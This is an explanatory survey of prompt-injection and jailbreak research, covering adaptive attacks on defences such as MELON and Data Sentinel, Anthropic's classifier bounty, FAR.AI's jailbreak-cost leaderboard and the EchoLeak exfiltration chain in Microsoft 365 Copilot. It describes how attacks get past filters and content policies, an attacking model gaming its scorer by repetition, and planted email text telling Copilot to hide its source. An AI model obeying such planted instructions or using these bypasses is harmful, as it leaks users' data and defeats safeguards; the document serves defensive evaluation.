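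| Search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts | Another model rates the result from 1 to 10 | Keep attempts that are strong and varied | Show the first model a new selection |
| People | A person writes or edits the text | Watch what the agent does | Pick the most promising attempt | Change tactics |

Gradients are much less useful for attacking text than images, because an attacker can darken a pixel slightly but can't move partway from one word to another. One well-known gradient attack uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a prompt ending about 20 word fragments long. Nasr and colleagues used this attack only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, and they generally recommend the other three methods.

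In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each task. It also received the section of the inventors' paper that explained how the defence worked. Against Data Sentinel, its first attempts were simple and failed, but it then found a few that partly worked and quickly improved them.

The search attack changed only the text, not the attacking model, and could make up to 800 queries in each scenario. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and a fraudster could send that many emails in an afternoon.

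Scoring can go wrong in any automated version of the loop. When the attacking model could choose the phrase that StruQ was supposed to keep out of the answer, it learned to repeat a string many times. Language models tend to continue a repetition, so this earned a high score without revealing anything about StruQ. The team therefore checked successful attacks by hand. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Active Attacks* that reinforcement learning can also settle on a few easy attacks and stop exploring others.

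The loop weakens the 2020 claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, but doesn't refute it. Software did most of the searching, but people still chose a method for each defence and, when using reinforcement learning, wrote a separate scoring rule.

### How MELON failed

MELON is a defence against prompt injection that runs the agent twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every action the agent tries to take. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent tries one of those actions again, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON flags the material as containing planted instructions.

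The attacker is a stranger who can put text where the agent will read it, such as in a calendar entry. They want the agent to do something its user never asked for, like sending an email to an outsider. They can't change the user's request, the model or MELON. The workplace in this test is simulated, but in a real one the same attack could leak private messages or delete files.

MELON relies on planted text having the same effect in both runs. The search attack used no knowledge of MELON, but it found text that had different effects by trial and error and succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues then gave the attacking model a full description of the defence. It soon produced text that made the agent misbehave during the user's request but not during the summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

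Keeping the second request secret would therefore do little to help MELON. Data Sentinel has a similar weakness. It checks whether text distracts a model from repeating a secret key, but the successful attacks redefined the user's task and did not interfere with the key.

### People against automated attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors typed text into a web page, which inserted it into an AgentDojo scenario, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length, so competitors had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

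The human attackers beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that the search attack had also tried, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

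Most submissions still failed. In one MELON challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. A company could fairly call that a large improvement, even though at least one attack always succeeded. The figures are noisy because people put in different amounts of effort. In another challenge, adding PromptGuard apparently raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.3% to 23.8%, and it is hard to see why a filter would help an attacker that much.

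### Whether the attackers were realistic

A defence's inventor could object that few criminals have this much access, time or computing power. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, interprets the results as applying to attackers who can see a model's gradients or find a detector's decision boundary.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they were asking whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They follow the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the system works. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. Some real defences do rely on how much computation an attack would need, but they require more than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break within 24 hours doesn't offer that protection.

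The objection about access is partly right. During the search attacks on filters, the attacking model received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a commercial product might not reveal. But the team used gradients against only one defence, and the competitors succeeded without gradients or confidence scores. The search also took few queries, so it probably did not need unusual resources.

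The objection about time seems stronger. The competitors could watch the agent's reasoning after every attempt, whereas a stranger who plants text in someone's calendar may never learn whether it worked. A live service might also notice dozens of strange messages and suspend the sender. If the defence is public, an attacker can avoid some of these obstacles by practising on a private copy. The effort an attack takes is worth measuring separately, as later tests of weapons safeguards do.

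### How defences have fared since

Research from 2026 confirms that adaptive attacks find more failures, though the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. Switching to the adaptive attack raised the average success rate from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B.

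A few defences have held. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine versions of a defended system against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every version that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception used ordinary software to check each reply before the user saw it, and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That is a strong result for a narrow task. Software can look for a secret that its owner already knows, but it would struggle to recognise every possible piece of harmful advice.

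Nasr and colleagues had left out some defences that restrict the agent's actions, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested one such defence, Progent, which checks each action against a set of permissions. A fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack to exploit the one part of Progent that relies on a language model, but it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

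This evidence is weaker than it looks. Narisetty and colleagues wrote one attack template and didn't revise it when it failed, so they never ran the full loop of attacking and revising. They suspect that disguising the attack also made it less persuasive to the agent. The agent used a small model. The researchers also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They admit most of these limits and describe the result as preliminary.

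OpenAI has tried to fix this weakness through training. Nasr and colleagues noted that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks throughout training, instead of using a fixed set. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with language models by training an attacker and several defenders against each other. The attacker found ways past every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. The company calls that model its most robust to prompt injection, but says that robustness in general is "far from solved".

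A model that resists weaker attackers can fail against a stronger one. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used 16 cooperating agents to attack each model in 100 invented scenarios. When Google's smaller Gemini Flash models ran the agents, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 queries. When Argon itself ran the agents, it resisted in 87, and in 66 once they had used their full budget of up to 320 queries.

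These rates don't measure how often a thief would succeed. The researchers gave the agents harmless goals, such as recording someone's blood pressure, because a model may refuse an obviously malicious action even after an injection has fooled it. They also switched off the protections that Google puts around its models.

### What a credible self-evaluation contains

Taken together, this work suggests that inventors who test their own defence should include:

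1. A threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works, with clear limits on what they can change. OpenAI's attacker, for instance, could alter one tool result or a few unimportant files, and earned nothing for an attack that broke the rules.
2. Several kinds of attack, each adapted to the defence and revised after it fails. Some should go after individual parts, since one weak part may be enough.
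3. Results for different numbers of attempts and different strengths of attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where the success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.
4. Human attackers who know the details of the defence. Nasr and colleagues suggest that inventors start with themselves, because they are often best placed to find the weaknesses.
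5. A check by hand that the successes are real, particularly if a model did the scoring.
6. The cost to honest users. Progent cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.
7. A version of the defence that outsiders can attack.

Inventors should also separate what they have proved from what they have measured. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) does this for a defence that decides which text may authorise an action. The paper gives a proof that untrusted text can never authorise an action, and no attacker in the tests got such text to do so, including one with full inside knowledge. It also claims that the model usually ignores planted instructions, but supports this only with tests, in which the model ignored 94% of a fixed set and did modestly worse against adaptive attacks.

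The attacks themselves are harder to share, because most teams keep theirs private to prevent misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attacker that other researchers could download and run. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios on an older Gemini model, while their own method broke 6, using at most 25 queries per scenario. An inventor who relied on the public tool would again be testing a defence against a weak attacker.

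A list like this can also become a fixed test. The 2018 study of image defences described warning signs of a spoiled gradient, and researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it had none of five of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence could pass this check and still have a spoiled gradient.

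## Jailbreaks against weapons safeguards: Anthropic's 2025 challenge and FAR.AI's 2026 cost tests

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paid outsiders to attack one of its defences, which is meant to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It announced the results in early 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the defence works and how the attackers fared.

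The safeguards are designed to stop an attacker who has no scientific training, can type into a chat window, and wants help with a long technical process. One dangerous answer wouldn't be enough. This person would need detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, and the answers would have to be reliable, because a novice can't tell when a model has made a mistake. The defence therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Finding one disproves the assumption that the safeguards will recognise dangerous material in any wording. In the worst case, the attacker could build a weapon that they could not have built without the model's help.

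### Turning rules into a filter

The defence consists of two safety classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. Both are language models that Anthropic trained in four steps, largely on artificial examples.

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the protected model may and may not discuss. It may explain school chemistry or list common medicines, for example, but may not help anyone acquire, purify or mass-produce restricted chemicals.
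2. A model without refusal training writes questions that cover all the categories, and then answers them.
3. Software translates and paraphrases this material and puts some of it inside known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Engineers add a large pool of harmless text and train the classifiers to tell harmful material from harmless.

The list of permitted topics keeps the classifiers from blocking too much. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and repeat the other steps.

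The input classifier checks the request, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears, but the system can't take back what they have already seen.

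Sharma and colleagues built more than one version of their classifiers, and the versions refused very different shares of traffic. The one that the bounty's participants attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would be intolerable in a product. An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons only, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. With the original, broader rules, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty's participants never attacked the improved versions, so the bounty's results don't apply to them.

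### A bounty for human attackers

Anthropic ran the human test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for people who find security flaws. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. Participants knew the system's design and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

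A language model graded the answers against a list of the key facts that an unprotected model tended to give for each question. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unprotected model's average. A universal jailbreak had to pass on all ten questions. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

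None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, and only nine passed more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report passed more than five questions, and the best participant passed six across all their reports.

Whether those nine reports count as failures depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field. Anthropic's follow-up paper summarises this as "a majority", and more than six out of ten is a majority. In their defence, the researchers argue that many of the passing answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. That seems plausible, but it also means the scores were not a reliable measure of danger.

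Sharma and colleagues also roughly estimated how much the defence would slow a real project. Their model, which they call illustrative, treats the project as a series of independent steps with a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of ten detailed answers in a row would then be about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). But the steps probably aren't independent, since a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. An attacker who gets a poor answer can also ask again.

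### How the successful attacks worked

Participants in the bounty tried role play, encodings, text inside pictures, and conversations that gradually became harmful. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading. Some people reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got very long answers that earned points through volume. None of the successful attempts used the well-known universal jailbreaks that had worked on models without classifiers.

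One report seemed to pass on everything, but the cause was a fault in the software around the model, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The flaw in Microsoft's case, outdated video software, was also outside the model.

In later testing, Anthropic found two more types of attack on the classifiers, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation.

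| Type of attack | What the attacker does | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent rewording | Removes the signs of harmful intent from a question | The graders' question and the attacker's question are still the same |
| Length | Gets a long, rambling answer | A higher score means a more dangerous answer |
| Deployment fault | Collects text that arrives after the filter has objected | The answer stops when the classifier flags it |
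| Reconstruction | Scatters a request through harmless material for the model to reassemble | A dangerous request will arrive in one piece |
| Output obfuscation | Gets the model to answer in agreed code words or metaphors | A dangerous answer will look dangerous on its own |

The last two can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. An attacker who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive bad advice, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find another that reduces accuracy less.

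### What the 2026 successor changed

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. A code word that means nothing on its own is easier to recognise beside the message that defined it. The new safeguard used about 50% more compute, so the team looked for ways to run it less often.

The final system has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation, so it runs on every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. Because a false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe can have a low threshold for flagging conversations.

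The researchers had human attackers test four systems, now using eight questions. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed on more than five questions, where passing again meant getting an answer with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
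| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost saving is impressive and probably the paper's firmest result. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%.

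The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. Its attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, one or none would be an ordinary result. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed over time.

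Attackers found four universal jailbreaks for the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none for the last two systems. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is a good reason to read "no universal jailbreak found" as meaning only that the people who looked didn't find one.

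### FAR.AI's kit of old tricks

Anthropic's figures can't be compared with another company's, because each company chooses its own questions, attackers and pass mark. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, attacked models from four companies in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which date from June and July 2026. FAR.AI also tests models for many developers before release, and Anthropic thanked it for attacking versions of its classifiers.

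The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, with a few of its own. It didn't copy published prompts word for word, since companies tend to block those. It adapted the idea behind each one into a form that would work with any request. The techniques fall into four groups:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example by presenting it as a gap in a technical document;
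- 21 additions, such as a character for the model to play or a claim of authority;
- 17 transformations, such as an encoding, a translation or turning the text into a picture;
- 6 fixed follow-up messages, such as a request for more detail.

An attack combines one core strategy with any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. More than 100 million combinations are possible. The team picked 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the core strategies. An experienced red-teamer then designed another 500, using the additions and encodings that tend to work.

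The attacks used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half are for information that is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and outside specialists reviewed these. In the other half, the harmful purpose is plain. A jailbreak has to get past both kinds, so it is less likely to pass the test by accident.

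Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested attacks in three rounds. For each model and field, an attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of another 24. In the last round, the team ran it on all 72 requests and called it universal if it worked on at least 75%. An attack counted as working on a request only if automated graders judged the answer compliant, relevant and specific enough.

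| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Average spent per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

A jailbreak needed to work in only one of the five fields to appear in this table. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every field. The full results contradict this, because neither the random nor the expert attacks included a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

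The random search also found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, probably because Google's service blocks most biology requests before the model begins to answer. When the team sent the requests without any jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of them at that stage, and SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80%. Google's service blocked none of the requests about explosives, cyberattacks, or nuclear and radiological weapons, and left the model to refuse them. This suggests that both companies had a working filter for one kind of weapon and had not extended it to most of the others.

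That supports the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with the results. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found version of these attacks works reliably on requests about weapons or hacking. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers: filters for requests and answers, monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal numbers, and training that stops a user's message from overriding the developer's rules. All of these are publicly documented, and some companies already use them. The standard is designed only to identify models with weaknesses their developers could have fixed, so a model that passes may still have others.

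### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The averages in the table divide everything the team spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Real attackers may need only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what one would cost somebody who tries combinations in random order. This attacker tests each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than half work, and otherwise tests it on 103 to confirm that it is reliable. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

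expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × correction for duplicates

Each combination takes 8 attempts, plus 95 more if it passes the first check, so the average is 8 + 95*s* attempts per combination, where *s* is the share that pass. The correction is there because ten successful combinations that all rely on one trick give the attacker fewer separate ways in than ten that rely on different tricks.

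Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of combinations pass the first check, and 1 in 50 combinations is universal. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs 35 cents, so testing about 50 combinations costs $17.50. If the successes overlap enough to triple the search, the expected cost is $52.50.

With the team's real figures, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both estimates leave out biology, where the search found nothing. The announcement's claim that both models "broke for under $300" is therefore true of the average cost per jailbreak but slightly too low for an attacker who wants just one from Gemini. Skipping the quick check raises the cost to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same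 under every setting the team tried.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the team gives a lower limit of about $14,200. By a standard statistical rule, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would. The limit is the cost of a search with those odds. It therefore depends on how long the team looked, and is better read as a report that they found nothing than as a price. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Grok and Gemini in biology, and for attackers who do or don't use the quick check, although those searches should have different costs.

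### What "held" means

None of the 1,500 combinations became a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any field. An attack that got answers to half of the requests would not have counted as universal, though it could still have revealed something dangerous.

The automated graders also undercounted successful jailbreaks. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. An attack that worked on 90% of requests might therefore appear to work on only about 69%, and miss the 75% mark. The undercount probably didn't hide much in the two strongest models, because the people checking found no successful jailbreaks among 200 answers from those models' predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

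A larger gap is that the team fixed every attack in advance. They left out adaptive attacks, the kind that defeated most of the twelve published defences, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. Cisco found a similar weakness in older models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4. When the attacks were spread over several messages, those rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%.

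According to the news site Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks that let GPT-5.6 Sol carry out long tasks in finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) also mentions a universal jailbreak that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave, who is FAR.AI's chief executive, therefore doesn't treat the leaderboard result as proof that the model is secure.

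The two findings are compatible because FAR.AI sent chat messages and graded the written replies, whereas the institute's finding concerns a model working through long tasks as an agent. OpenAI had looked for such weaknesses before release. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes automated searches for universal jailbreaks, attacks by outside experts, and a system that can pause a risky answer while a more capable model reviews it. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, works on a fix and tests again. This process is sensible, but it doesn't show that any particular fix has worked.

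Claude Fable 5's result needs similar caution, since the model went offline soon after launch over a reported jailbreak of its cyber safeguards. FAR.AI's test also used only harmful requests. Anthropic's service blocked all of them in the runs without a jailbreak, but a model that refused everything would have done just as well. Judging a safeguard also requires knowing the share of ordinary traffic it refuses, a figure Anthropic reported for its own classifiers.

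### Whether cost is the right measure

Given enough time, people have found ways past nearly every safeguard, so measuring how much a jailbreak costs distinguishes models better than testing whether one is possible. It also fits the aim of Microsoft's break-fix cycles, which is to make an attack cost more than it gains. FAR.AI's ranking doesn't seem to be a quirk of its method, since F5 (2026), a company that sells security products, put Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own security ranking in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

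But an attacker has to find a jailbreak only once, and the people who use it afterward don't need to be skilled. If a thousand people share one that cost $14,200 to find, the cost is $14.20 each, and in practice most would pay nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people publish their jailbreaks on the social network X, that others may have a reason to sell theirs, and that some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. They also cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking.

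Sharing does have a drawback for attackers, because a jailbreak that thousands of people use is easier for the company to notice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix one once they know about it. A secret jailbreak may last longer but helps fewer people. This limits the objection, but less than it seems to, because FAR.AI broke two leading models mostly by rewording ideas that were already public, and a fix can't recall answers that people have already saved.

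A better measure than FAR.AI's estimate would also include how long a jailbreak lasts and what each use costs. OpenAI, for instance, watches for patterns of misuse across accounts, so somebody who asks dozens of weapons questions may have to keep opening new accounts. The estimate also assumes that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, which makes it too low for most people, and that they search at random, which makes it too high for an expert. The experienced red-teamer's combinations succeeded 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 (385 out of 500), compared with 6.3% for the random ones, so an expert would need only one or two tries to find one that works.

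Because the refund was worth £100, it was fairly easy to say when an attack on the shop was no longer profitable. There is no such figure for someone who wants to kill a large number of people, and many individuals could afford $14,200, which a terrorist group could raise more easily still. So a low price is good evidence that a safeguard is inadequate, but a high price isn't good evidence that it is adequate.

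An attacker can also choose which model to attack. If Claude Fable 5 refuses to help with a chemical weapon, the attacker can break Grok 4.5 for $102, and that is the cost that matters if Grok's answers are as useful. Timm and colleagues checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or would help anyone beyond what is already available. They cite research that found that as models become more capable, they keep their abilities when jailbroken, which is a reason to worry. Until someone tests the answers, the leaderboard shows only how much it costs to get a model to cooperate, and we don't know how much the answers would add to an attacker's capabilities.

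## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

EchoLeak was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other workplace software. The injection was indirect, meaning the instructions came from a stranger and the user was the victim. An outsider could email an employee and later receive private data from the employee's files, without the employee clicking anything.

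Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the lab's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, analyses the public information but doesn't reproduce the attack, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Aim Labs.

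### From the mailbox to the attacker

Before Copilot's model answers a question, ordinary software searches the user's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant material and adds it to the prompt. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model answer questions about documents that weren't in its training data. It can also put a stranger's email in the same prompt as a confidential file.

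The attack began with a text-only email, so a spam filter scanning for malware had little to find. Microsoft also ran classifiers to keep planted instructions away from the model. Aim Labs got past them by writing the instructions as if for the human recipient, without mentioning AI. Office email is full of requests to colleagues, and the classifiers relied on instructions for a model looking different from those.

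Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email while answering a question about something else. Access controls let only employees use Copilot and limited it to material the employee asking could read. Because access depended on who was asking and not on who wrote the material, a stranger's email counted as part of the employee's own records. Aim Labs made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covered many common office topics. They had considered a cleverer method involving garbled copies of the text, but they didn't know how Copilot's search worked, and the simple version was enough.

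The model then treated the email's text as instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its prompt, and put it into the attacker's web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside the company directs the model to trusted data inside the company. The attack broke the assumption that the model would use retrieved text only as information, and neither account describes a safeguard that enforced this.

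Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the data had to leave through its reply. Two safeguards stood in the way.

- A filter removed links to outside websites. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed another valid format. The researchers used that format for an image rather than a link, because browsers fetch images automatically and nobody would have to click.
- A content security policy, which is a list of sites from which a web page may load material, stopped the browser from fetching images from unknown sites. Microsoft's own services were on the list, and one belonging to Teams would fetch other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker. The policy assumed that a request to an approved site would go no further.

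Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee. The attacker therefore included an instruction not to mention the email. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack, but the employee still had to ask Copilot something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Copilot scanned email in the background, but both technical accounts describe a search that starts with a question. Ravia doesn't say how often Copilot retrieved the email or followed its instructions, so the demonstration proves that the whole chain could work, but not how reliably.

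The five questions have short answers in this case.

1. Who is the attacker? Anyone who can get an email delivered to an employee.
2. What do they want? Confidential information, perhaps to sell or to use for extortion.
3. What can they reach? The employee's mailbox. They can't question Copilot or see its replies.
4. Which assumption do they break? That anything in an employee's mailbox is safe to combine with the company's files.
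5. What harm follows? A leak of anything in the model's prompt, including earlier chat messages and whatever Copilot has retrieved. This is less than everything the employee can open, but the attacker can ask for the most sensitive part.

### The fix, and whether anyone lost data

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The fix took about five months from the report. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's technology chief, told Goldman that was very long for a flaw like this. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May. Gruss said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

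Neither company has publicly described the fix in full. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the overlooked link format and embedded images from external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

There is no public evidence that anyone used EchoLeak to steal data. Microsoft told Fortune that its customers were unaffected, and Aim Labs knew of no victims. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, includes an assessment that the US cybersecurity agency CISA made three days after the announcement, which recorded no exploitation. An employee would have been unlikely to notice an attack. Microsoft is in the best position to know whether one happened, because the requests passed through its services, but it hasn't explained how it checked.

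The same entry lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US standards agency NIST. Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one protected part of a system into another and could alter some data. NIST disagreed on both points. Microsoft seems closer to right about the crossing, since the attack started in a stranger's email and reached the company's internal files.

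Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, a customer's administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack. They could probably have limited the damage, though, because Microsoft sells controls that keep files with certain labels away from Copilot.

### Why testing the parts could miss it

Each part of the system could have passed a reasonable test on its own. The tests below are invented examples of what the team responsible for each part might run.

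| Part | A test it could pass | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | It flags an email that gives orders to an AI assistant | An email that appears to give orders to a person |
| Access rules | They turn away an outsider who tries to use Copilot | An outsider's text in an employee's mailbox |
| Link filter | It removes an ordinary link to an outside site | Another valid way of writing the link |
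| Image policy | The browser refuses an image from an unknown site | An approved site that fetches material from elsewhere |
| Teams service | It fetches the address it receives | An address that contains stolen data |

The Teams service is the clearest example, because it was built to fetch web addresses. On its own, this was at worst what Felten would call a harmless failure. It became dangerous because another team had put Teams on Copilot's list of approved sites and a stranger's email could determine which address Copilot requested.

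The attack combined weaknesses, but the one in the link filter was an ordinary bug. A tester who knew all the link formats could have found it without thinking about AI. Fixing it would have blocked this way of leaking data, even if the classifier still missed the email.

Testing the whole chain would be more likely to catch this kind of failure. A tester could put a made-up secret in a trial mailbox, send an email from outside, ask Copilot some everyday questions, and look for the secret in every outgoing request. The tester would have to monitor requests from Microsoft's servers as well as from the browser, because in EchoLeak the browser contacted only Microsoft.

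Microsoft had already faced a simpler version of this problem. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025), published a month after EchoLeak became public, describes how an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, had reported a leak through images and how the company stopped data from leaking that way. Microsoft says it looks for variants of every reported flaw, but considers an injection a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data. That is a practical way to rank bug reports, but it could leave in place the harmless failures that Felten wanted designers to remove.

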